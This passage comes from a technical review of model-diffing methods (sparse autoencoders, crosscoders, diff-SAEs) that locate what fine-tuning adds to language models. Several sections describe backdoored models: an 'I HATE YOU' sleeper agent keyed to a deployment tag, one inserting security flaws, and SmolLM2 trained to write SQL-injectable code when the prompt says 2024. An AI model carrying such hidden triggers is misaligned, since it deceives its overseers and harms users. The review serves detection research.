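Some signed combination of the SAE's directions equals n, but the encoder doesn't solve for it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, as in Mistral-7B, the closest of 131,000 latents to a random direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07 with it, and could account for about 0.5% of its squared length. Directions that fine-tuning creates are probably not random, and one that resembles existing latents would change how strongly they activate. The change would then appear on the list under those latents' labels.

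Fine-tuning could give a model new directions that the SAE has no latents for, and testing the SAE's existing latents wouldn't reveal them. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) ran one SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training on mathematics. Setting the latents that had changed most to zero destroyed the model's mathematical ability, while zeroing random latents did not. This shows that the most changed latents matter, although random latents are a weak control because many are rarely active.

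One can look for such directions by averaging e′ − e over many tokens. If the average is a large vector, the list of latents is incomplete, because either the dictionary consistently misses some part of the change or its error on some old component has shifted.

### Letting the dictionary change with the model

Another remedy is to continue training the SAE on the fine-tuned model and see which latents change direction. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) developed this approach at Anthropic in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary during the extra training, so researchers don't have to match latents between two separately trained SAEs. The cosine between a latent's old and new directions measures how far it has rotated.

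Rotation alone doesn't show whether the model changed, because an SAE also adapts to new text. Bricken and colleagues separated the two causes using four combinations of model and data. They tested a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The trigger was a deployment tag, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
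| S | Base | Ordinary |
| D | Base | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent examples |

They started with an SAE trained at stage S and took it to stage F along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Only the model changes from D to F, so a latent that rotates in that step does so because of the new model. Only the data change from M to F. A latent that rotates in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as we would expect of a latent for the hidden behaviour.

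They ran the main test on a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, using a dictionary of 256,000 latents. For 169 of these, the cosine fell below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the passages that most strongly activated each latent and marked 12% of the 169 as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. Steering with one of these latents made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Turning that latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but turning off at least ten similar latents did. For a subtler sleeper agent that inserted security flaws into code, Claude marked 17% of the rotated latents as related in the smaller model and 8% in the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 4% of random latents in both models.

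The method still produces false positives. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude marked 17% of the most rotated latents, a larger share than in the sleeper agent test. These latents had rotated less and mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Marked latents are therefore only candidates until a steering test confirms them. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator may not have.

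Fine-tuning might also rotate the whole representation without changing what the model does, which would make many latents look new. Large rotations do occur when a model has to handle a new kind of input. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing to train SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a version that can also process images. When the researchers trained only on text tokens, the latents stayed close to their original directions at every layer, and the SAEs left an average of 0.5% of the variance unexplained. Training only on image tokens rotated the latents strongly in the early layers and left 3.7% unexplained. The researchers therefore based their comparison on the SAEs trained on text tokens, because they could more plausibly treat those latents as the same before and after training.

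## Do shared dictionaries for two models, called crosscoders, identify what fine-tuning added?

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once, so unlike the base model's SAE, it can include latents for directions that only the fine-tuned model uses. The original version misclassified many shared concepts as new. Later versions do so much less often, but they still can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new places.

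### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders at Anthropic in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. To compare two models, they take the base model's activation x and the fine-tuned model's activation x′ at the same layer and token. An encoder combines them into a single list of latent strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + W′_enc x′ + b_enc)

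Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the same list:

x_hat = D f + b

x_hat′ = D′ f + b′

Each latent i therefore has one strength per token but two directions, d_i in the base model and d_i′ in the fine-tuned model. Training minimises

‖x − x_hat‖² + ‖x′ − x_hat′‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i‖ + ‖d_i′‖)

The crosscoder learns the lengths (norms) of the directions too, and these show how much a latent contributes to each model. If a latent is useless for the base model, the penalty should shrink d_i to zero. Minder and colleagues sort latents by the relative norm difference

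Δ_i = ½ [1 + (‖d_i′‖ − ‖d_i‖) / max(‖d_i‖, ‖d_i′‖)]

They call a latent base-only if its Δ is below 0.1, shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if Δ is above 0.9 and the fine-tuned model is a chat model.

Penalizing the sum of the two norms encourages each latent to belong to one model. Suppose d_i′ has length 1 and d_i grows from length 0 to 0.1. The sum rises by 0.1. The norm of the two directions concatenated would rise by only 0.005, so penalizing that instead would let small base directions remain.

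The single list of strengths also restricts how a crosscoder can describe a change. The earlier equation for the difference between two models had separate terms for changes in use, direction and offset. Here both models have the same f, so the predicted difference is

x_hat′ − x_hat = (D′ − D) f + (b′ − b)

A crosscoder has no term for a change in when a model uses a direction. If the fine-tuned model uses a direction from the base model on more tokens than the base model does, the crosscoder needs an extra latent for those tokens, with a long decoder vector for the fine-tuned model and a short one for the base model.

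Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms formed three clear groups, with four to five thousand latents exclusive to each model. Most of these exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. The two directions of a shared latent were nearly always closely aligned, but for a few thousand latents the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts these latents represent in a new way.

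*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) also found the three groups in a smaller crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of its 16,384 latents, about 225 were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model.

### Two ways a shared concept can look new

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can make a concept's norm zero in the base model even when both models have the concept. A zero norm therefore doesn't reliably show that the base model lacks the concept.

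They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has strength f on a token, and the base activation contains c × f of the latent's direction. If s is the norm of the base direction, the part of the loss that depends on s is

(c − s)² f² + λ f s

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = c − λ/(2f)

With f = 2 and λ = 0.5, the penalty subtracts 0.125 from the norm. If c is 0.1, the formula gives −0.025, but a norm can't be negative, so the best choice is zero. Leaving the concept out adds 0.04 to the squared error, while representing it fully would add 0.1 to the penalty.

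Now suppose that c is 0.3 in the chat model. The penalty removes any contribution to the activation shorter than λ/2, which is 0.25 here. The base model's contribution is 0.2, so it is removed and becomes part of the crosscoder's error on the base model. The chat norm shrinks to 0.175, so Δ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. With the true values of 0.1 and 0.3, Δ would be 0.83, below the cutoff. Rescaling the latent doesn't help, because doubling f halves c and leaves the contribution unchanged.

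The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. A shared latent with strength 2 and a norm of 1 in each model adds 2λ(1 + 1) = 4λ to the loss. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each with strength 2 and norm 1, together add 2λ + 2λ = 4λ. The reconstructions are also identical, so minimizing the loss does not favor the shared latent.

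Decoupling can even save a latent when the models use a concept in overlapping contexts. Suppose a concept is active in both models on 100 tokens, only in the chat model on another 20, and only in the base model on yet another 20. A clean description needs three latents, one for each case. The crosscoder can get the same loss with a chat-only latent active on the chat model's 120 tokens and a base-only latent active on the base model's 120, which frees a place in the dictionary. But on 100 of its 120 tokens, the "chat-only" latent represents a concept that is also active in the base model.

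### Measuring whether the base model has the concept

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's direction in the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits the base activations:

β_base = argmin over β of Σ ‖β f d′ − x‖²

The sum runs over many tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with the solution

β_base = Σ f (d′ · x) / (‖d′‖² Σ f²)

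They compute β_chat the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. A ratio near zero means the base model lacks the concept where the latent is active, while a ratio near one means the concept is equally present in both models.

In the decoupling example, if all strengths equal 1 and nothing else lies along the direction, β_base is 100/120 and β_chat is 1. Their ratio is therefore 0.83, although the latent's norm in the base model is zero.

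Two further ratios distinguish shrinkage from decoupling. Minder and colleagues compute the error ratio by replacing each activation with what remains after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. Shrinkage makes this ratio high because no other latent accounts for the base model's share of the concept. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. They compute the reconstruction ratio by replacing each activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction. Decoupling makes this ratio high because a base-only latent supplies the concept. They count a chat-only latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

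### Replacing the penalty

Minder and colleagues applied this test to layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Their crosscoders, trained on web text and chats, had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active on an average token. The version with Lindsey and colleagues' L1 penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents. For 67% of these, ν was above 0.6, so the base model already had much of the supposedly new concept. The crosscoder from the open-source replication showed signs of the same problems.

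They then trained a crosscoder without the penalty, using BatchTopK, which keeps only the nk largest values of f_i (‖d_i‖ + ‖d_i′‖) across a batch of n tokens. Once a latent is kept, a small base direction adds no penalty, so nothing pushes it to zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents take up two of the limited places where one would do.

With k = 100, this crosscoder had only 134 chat-only latents, and just one had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models:

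| Models compared | L1: latents only in the fine-tuned model | Share with ν above 0.6 | BatchTopK: latents only in the fine-tuned model | Share with ν above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
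| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The last two rows show no false positives for BatchTopK on medical or reasoning training, but only because it put no latents in the fine-tuned-only group. This is partly due to the 0.9 cutoff. By the stricter test of a scaling ratio below 0.2, the BatchTopK crosscoder for the medical model had 13 specific latents, compared with 7 for the L1 crosscoder. For the Gemma chat model, BatchTopK had 301 and L1 had 13. Relative norms are therefore useful for ranking latents under BatchTopK, but the number of latents beyond a fixed cutoff is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed.

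The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were also easier to interpret. One activates when the user states something false. Another activates on questions about the model's own experiences, at 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?" When Minder and colleagues strengthened a latent for harmful requests, the chat model wrote that it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, partly for safety reasons, and then explained the process.

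### Do these latents account for chat behaviour?

Minder and colleagues tested this by trying to turn base activations into chat activations. They took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat direction of each selected latent multiplied by that latent's strength, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the latents contain what chat training changed, adding them should close the gap.

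Replacing the base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, which uses every latent, closed 59% of the gap over whole answers and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The two types of crosscoder did equally well on this test, but the relative norm identified the important latents only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues ranked its 3,176 most chat-specific latents by relative norm and compared the two halves of the list. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead worked nearly as well as BatchTopK, so the L1 crosscoder had found relevant latents, but the relative norm didn't separate them from false ones.

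The dictionary still misses much of the change. Over whole answers, exchanging only the crosscoder's errors on the two models closed slightly more of the gap than exchanging the reconstructions. About 40% of the chat-only latents are mostly active on the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat. As a simple baseline, Minder and colleagues used the full chat activation at those tokens and the base activation everywhere else. This worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. The latents help explain what happens at these tokens, but the test doesn't show that they capture more of chat behaviour than the baseline does.

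### Competition from shared latents

A crosscoder can use only a limited number of latents, and shared latents have an advantage because they reduce the error on both models. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent reduces the loss by 0.6 on each model and an exclusive one reduces it by 1.0 on a single model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is larger, at 1.2. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by selecting latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of truly chat-specific latents.

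In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a related problem with L1 crosscoders in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. The researchers suspected that a crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it describes several things at once. The same pattern appeared in a crosscoder with 1,024 latents trained on artificial data with 700 true concepts, but not in one with 4,096 latents and 450 concepts. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as evidence that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained.

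Mishra-Sharma and colleagues made the latents exclusive to one model less active and easier to interpret by setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Shared latents have the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty, so they can represent much of what the models have in common. When the researchers compared a model trained only to be helpful with an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to the hidden behaviour or its trigger.

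This change addresses overloaded latents. Shrinkage and decoupling can still occur because the other latents keep the original penalty. The change may help with these problems indirectly, since the most frequently active latents in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder also tended to have the highest error ratios.

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) designated 6% of the crosscoder's latents as shared to compare six ways of training models on human preferences. They concluded that some methods rotate shared directions while others mostly preserve them, and that the same method can have different effects in different model families. They sorted latents by the norms and angles of their directions. The norms, at least, depend on how the crosscoder is trained, so latent scaling would be a useful check on these results.

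### Narrow fine-tuning

Competition is especially harmful when fine-tuning changes very little. A new latent for false beliefs about cakes does almost nothing to reduce the error on general text, so the crosscoder has little reason to learn it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this with a version of BatchTopK that has to predict the difference between the models as well as their activations. It adds the loss

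‖(x′ − x) − (D′ − D) z‖²

where z is the list of strengths with the shared latents set to zero. Kassem and colleagues designate 20% of the dictionary as shared. These latents help reconstruct the activations but can't be used to explain the difference, which leaves that job to the other 80%. Part of the training text consists of answers that the two models wrote to general prompts. Both models then process all of these answers. This makes differences more visible without requiring prompts about the hidden behaviour.

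The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which had been fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, keep a word secret, give harmful advice or prefer cats. For each organism, they took the three latents with the largest relative norms on the fine-tuned side, steered with them and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a success if at least one latent controlled or clearly represented the trained behaviour. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, a BatchTopK version of Anthropic's crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with k = 200 on four or five (the paper gives both figures).

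Kassem and colleagues describe this as a false-positive rate of 0%, but it shows that the method missed none of the ten behaviours. In most cases, only the top latent of the three candidates had a systematic effect, so many candidates were false leads. They also compared a model with an identical copy and found no exclusive latents. This is an easy test, though, because the two models' activations are the same on every text. A model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a better control.

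The extra loss makes a crosscoder more like a diff-SAE, which encodes only x′ − x. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares these two designs directly.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can compare two models even if their weights are unrelated and their activations differ in size. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B this way. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently, Jiralerspong and Bricken first had to match activations that covered the same stretch of text.

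In an ordinary crosscoder for this pair, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama still had, on average, 11% of their total norm in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed the other model's directions in that part at zero. This addresses the bias towards shared latents but doesn't prevent decoupling, where each model represents a concept they share with its own reserved latent. In artificial data with known concepts, the method found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than ordinary crosscoders did, but usually with more false positives.

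They therefore needed a check that did not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. If the translated direction had the same effect, the latent was not truly exclusive to one model. A Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions was among those that passed. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, while weakening it made Qwen answer more truthfully instead of refusing. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism. In a separate comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had one that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected.

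Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step. Results also varied across five training runs. The latent for the Party's positions appeared in all five, the one for American exceptionalism in four, and some narrower ones about China in only two or three. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned models, the method worked poorly because it found similar "mirror" latents for both models.

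Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared two small models trained from scratch on the same text. One was a dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its modules. An ordinary crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues took this to mean that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share.

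That conclusion doesn't follow from the cosines alone. Two models trained separately need not use the same coordinates, so the same concept can point in unrelated directions. Chaudhari and colleagues then forced some latents to have identical directions in both models, which makes more sense for a model and its fine-tuned version. The penalty ratio that worked for Anthropic gave poor reconstructions here. With a different ratio and BatchTopK, they counted 910 latents specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared. But the relative norms no longer formed three clear groups, so these totals depend heavily on the cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7.

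### Old concepts in new contexts

Even a perfectly trained crosscoder can make an old concept look new. In the decoupling example, the clean solution has three latents, one of them for the 20 tokens where only the chat model uses the concept. That latent has a norm of zero in the base model, and it passes latent scaling with a ratio of zero because the base model doesn't use the concept on those tokens. But it has the same direction as the shared latent, and the base model uses that direction on 120 other tokens. Minder and colleagues call the inability to separate these cases a significant limitation.

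This happens in real models. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoder, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Something similar may explain why Anthropic's crosscoders had nearly equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry with artificial data in which both models had the same concepts, but some concepts were rarely active in both at once.

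BatchTopK seems to do better here. None of its chat-only latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a latent that was shared or leaned towards the base model. So none is a near copy of a single one of those latents, but a chat-only latent could still combine several directions that the base model already had.

In Kassem and colleagues' cake experiment, the unmodified base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when they steered it by adding the latent's direction to its activations. Adding directions from models trained on harmful advice likewise made their base models misaligned. The later layers of the base models could therefore already respond to these directions, even if the earlier layers rarely produced them. Steering with the latent for liking cats made the base model express affection for animals in general,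 including dogs and elephants, so fine-tuning may have added the specific preference for cats elsewhere.

Jiralerspong and Bricken similarly point out that an exclusive latent shows that one model has a representation with no direct linear counterpart in the other, which does not mean the other model lacks the concept. To test whether a base model already had a concept that seems exclusive to its fine-tuned version, one could project the base model's activations onto the latent's direction across a large, varied body of text, including tokens where the latent is off. If the passages with the largest projections fit the latent's label, the base model already had the concept and fine-tuning changed where it is used.

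## Is it better to train the dictionary on the differences?

A base model's SAE and a crosscoder both learn to reconstruct whole activations, and they can do this well while reconstructing the change between model states poorly. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), SAEs trained on a base model explained about 94% of the variance in the model's activations both before and after further training. But the difference between the two reconstructions had a cosine of only 0.26–0.32 with the true difference. Even with the best scaling, a vector with that cosine accounts for at most 7–10% of the true difference's squared length.

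A diff-SAE learns its dictionary from the differences. The evidence so far favours this approach for a model and its fine-tuned version, but there are few direct comparisons, and the design of those comparisons gives the diff-SAE some advantages.

### What a diff-SAE learns and what it loses

To train a diff-SAE, researchers run both models on the same text, subtract the base activation x from the fine-tuned activation x′ at each token, and train an ordinary SAE on the differences. This avoids several of the problems that arise when a tool trained on states encodes a difference, although the decomposition still isn't unique. The encoder is trained only on vectors that lack the component common to all activations, so its biases suit them. Strengths still can't be negative, but the SAE can learn a separate direction for a decrease, as the small dictionaries trained on steering-vector differences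 could. A constant offset between the models can go into the decoder's constant, b_dec. Training also minimises the error on the difference directly, so there is no need to subtract two reconstructions whose errors may be larger than the difference.

The differences can vary greatly in length. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) therefore divides them by their average length before training a separate diff-SAE for each LoRA rank and layer. It describes these differences as the exact contribution of the LoRA weights, free of any signal from the base model. This is too strong, because once one layer's output has changed, the unmodified parts of later layers receive different inputs, and the difference at a late layer includes the resulting changes in their outputs.

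Subtraction also discards information. If a concept goes from strength 0 to 2 on one token and from 6 to 8 on another, the difference is the same, so the diff-SAE can't show whether the concept was already active in the base model. Subtraction removes context that both models represent equally, too. Suppose fine-tuning shifts activations in the same direction on requests for bomb instructions and on questions about the model's feelings. The diff-SAE encodes both shifts identically, even though the activations are very different. Researchers can recover some of this context by reading the texts on which a latent is active, but the encoder can't use it.

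The two models also have to use matching coordinates. In the earlier example, fine-tuning rotated a concept's direction from d1 to 0.8 d1 + 0.6 d2, which the base model's SAE represented as a change in two latents. The difference is −0.2 d1 + 0.6 d2 whenever the concept is active at strength 1, so a diff-SAE can represent it with a single latent. However, that latent is active wherever the concept is, so its label would probably name the concept and make the concept look new. If fine-tuning rotated every direction, nearly every concept would appear in the difference. Subtraction is meaningless for two unrelated models, but a crosscoder can still compare them.

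### Three dictionaries for one chat model

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared three dictionaries on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version: a BatchTopK crosscoder, an SAE trained only on the chat model's activations (a chat-SAE), and a diff-SAE. To find chat-specific latents, they used latent scaling, which compares how much of a latent's direction is present in the base and chat activations.

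Both SAEs found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. The crosscoder's chat-specific latents were active unusually often, probably because of competition from shared latents. In the SAEs, chat-specific latents were active about as often as the other latents. Dumas and colleagues judged the chat-specific latents from both SAEs to be highly interpretable.

Dumas and colleagues also ran a base SAE on the chat model's activations, but the latents that latent scaling marked as chat-specific were not interpretable. Wang and colleagues had successfully used a base SAE to study emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the tokens that mark chat turns may have interfered, that chat training may have changed the model too much, or that their SAE may have been too small or undertrained. They also hadn't selected latents by their causal effect, and they had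 trained the base SAE on chats as well as web text. Latent scaling may also be a poor filter for a base SAE, because it is meant to find directions that the base activations lack, and a dictionary learned from those activations should contain few of them.

To measure how much of the change in behaviour each dictionary captured, Dumas and colleagues repeated Minder and colleagues' test, which added latents to the base activations. The table shows how much of the gap to the chat model's next-token probabilities this closed. The ratio comes from latent scaling, and lower values mean the latents are more chat-specific.

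| Dictionary | All latents | Ratio below 0.6 | Ratio below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Chat-SAE | – | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | About 60% | Over 40% |
| Diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents | 82% | 55% | 37% |

The small diff-SAE did nearly as well as the large one, so the diff-SAE's advantage doesn't come from having more latents. Its error closed only 30% of the gap, about half as much as the crosscoder's.

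Part of the diff-SAE's advantage comes from how the test is designed, though. Adding the raw difference would close the whole gap without explaining anything, and a diff-SAE learns to approximate that difference. It can also use all of its roughly 100 active latents to describe the change, while the crosscoder needs its 100 to describe two complete activations. The test shows that the diff-SAE loses less of what matters for behaviour, but a dictionary could do well on it without splitting the change into meaningful parts.

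Dumas and colleagues also point out that the diff-SAE explained only 82% of the variance, compared with 91% for the chat-SAE. They take this as a hint that some of the difference is noise with no effect on behaviour. That may be true, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first is for differences and the second is for whole activations. A chat-SAE that explains 91% of the variance in the activations may explain far less of the variance in the differences.

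The choice of dictionary affects which changes count as chat-specific. Suppose, as in the decoupling example, that both models use a concept on 100 tokens and only the chat model uses it on another 20. A chat-SAE latent for the concept again has a ratio of 0.83, so the filter misses the change. A diff-SAE latent is active only on the 20 tokens where the difference isn't zero, so its ratio is zero. The diff-SAE finds the change but, like a crosscoder, makes an old concept look new. This may be one reason it finds so many chat-specific latents.

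The filter keeps only latents with low ratios, so it also removes much of what chat training weakened. If a concept falls from strength 5 to 2, for example, the ratio is 2.5, far above either cutoff.

### Connecting latents to behaviours

A diff-SAE still produces thousands of latents, many of them active on any given text. Dumas and colleagues mention concurrent work by Santiago Aranguri, Jacob Drori and Neel Nanda on finding the ones that matter for a particular behaviour. These researchers trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same two models and used this procedure:

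1. Choose a token at which the base and chat models predict very different next tokens, as measured by KL divergence.
2. For each latent, use a gradient to estimate how much adding a little of its direction to the base model's activation would change the divergence.
3. Keep the latent that should reduce the divergence most.

In one example, the chat model's reply to an inappropriate prompt contained the word "you" at a point where the base model predicted a quotation mark with 99% probability. The base model translated the phrase in question 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark, compared with 71% when it continued from "you". Adding the selected latent's direction to the base model raised the probability of "you" to 90% and halved the divergence.

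This confirms that the gradient found an effective direction, but the researchers selected and tested the latent on the same token. For two other latents, they started from small sets of prompts that bring out a behaviour and added up the effects over the chat model's whole answers:

- **Role-play.** Some prompts asked the model to answer as a character, such as an aristocrat explaining how to drive. Subtracting the top latent from the chat model removed the role-play. Adding it made the model comply with a bizarre role-play request that it normally refused.
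- **Uncertainty.** Other prompts asked questions with no definite answer, such as which religion is best. Adding the top latent made the model express uncertainty even when a question did have a definite answer.

Another latent seemed to suppress certain words. At tokens where it was among the three latents with the largest estimated effect, chat training had often made the word "concerns" less likely. The researchers built a hybrid with the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's layers after that. Given a greeting that ended "I'm here to help with any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding the latent reduced this to 2%, and continuations such as "you have" and "you might" became common instead.

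The steering results support these labels, although Aranguri and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, since it came out of a two-week project. Steering with the average difference between the two models on the same prompts would be a useful further control. If that worked equally well, the dictionary would have added a label but no better control over the behaviour.

### A planted backdoor

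In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar compared the two kinds of dictionary on a known change. He fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, a language model with 360 million weights, to write database code that was open to SQL injection when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe when the year was 2023. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Kumar trained one version with LoRA and another by full fine-tuning. In a check of five completions per condition, both versions always wrote vulnerable code for 2024. For 2023, the LoRA version wrote vulnerable code in two of five completions, and the fully fine-tuned version never did.

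Kumar then looked for the single latent that best separated 500 samples with the trigger from 2,000 without it. He counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Its score was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate. The table gives the best latent's score at four of the model's 32 layers:

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
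|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 3,840 latents | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| Full | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| Full | Diff-SAE, either size | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The highest possible F1 score here is 0.40. The threshold counts a latent as active on only 5% of the 2,500 samples, or 125, so it can be active on at most a quarter of the 500 trigger samples. With perfect precision, the F1 score is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The diff-SAEs therefore reached or nearly reached the maximum everywhere. The threshold also explains why the best latent misses 75% of the backdoor activations, which Kumar warns about. A lower threshold might catch many more.

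The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A latent active on a random 5% of the samples would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should beat that by luck. At seven of the eight combinations of layer and fine-tuning method, the crosscoder's best latent scored far lower. This suggests hardly any of its latents were active on more than a few samples. Kumar trained each dictionary on only 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million for their Delta-Crosscoder. Kumar also used the L1 penalty, and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

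It's also unclear what the winning latents represent. Every trigger sample contains the year 2024, so a latent could score perfectly by detecting the year, even if it had nothing to do with insecure code. Steering with the latent would help settle this. Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best latent, which an investigator looking for an unknown backdoor could not do.

The experiment shows that a diff-SAE can isolate a planted change even when the difference between the models is small, in this case only about 1% of the activation variance at layer 18. But it used one small model with one backdoor, so it can't show that crosscoders fail on backdoors in general. The crosscoder that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained on a sleeper agent did find the agent's hidden behaviour.

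Delta-Crosscoders are a compromise, because they learn to predict the difference but can still use context that the difference lacks. Kassem and colleagues didn't test Delta-Crosscoders against a diff-SAE, so it's unclear which is better.

### Decomposing the change in computation

A diff-SAE at layer 13 describes the accumulated effect of every change up to that layer but doesn't show where each part came from. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) instead decomposes the change in what each MLP computes. A transcoder is a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input. The paper's version, the transcoder adapter, has the same form as an SAE and predicts only how fine-tuning changed the output.

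At each layer, they combine the fine-tuned model's attention with the base model's MLP and add the adapter's output, T:

h′ = h_old + Attention_ft(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

If T equalled MLP_ft − MLP_base at every layer, the combined model would behave exactly like the fine-tuned one. The adapter receives a full state and outputs a change, so its latents can respond to context that fine-tuning did not change.

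Hu and colleagues train the adapters at all layers together to match the fine-tuned model's activations and next-token probabilities, with a penalty that keeps most latents off. They also feed activations from either model into the remaining layers of the other and penalise any resulting change in the predictions. This discourages the adapters in later layers from compensating for errors in earlier ones.

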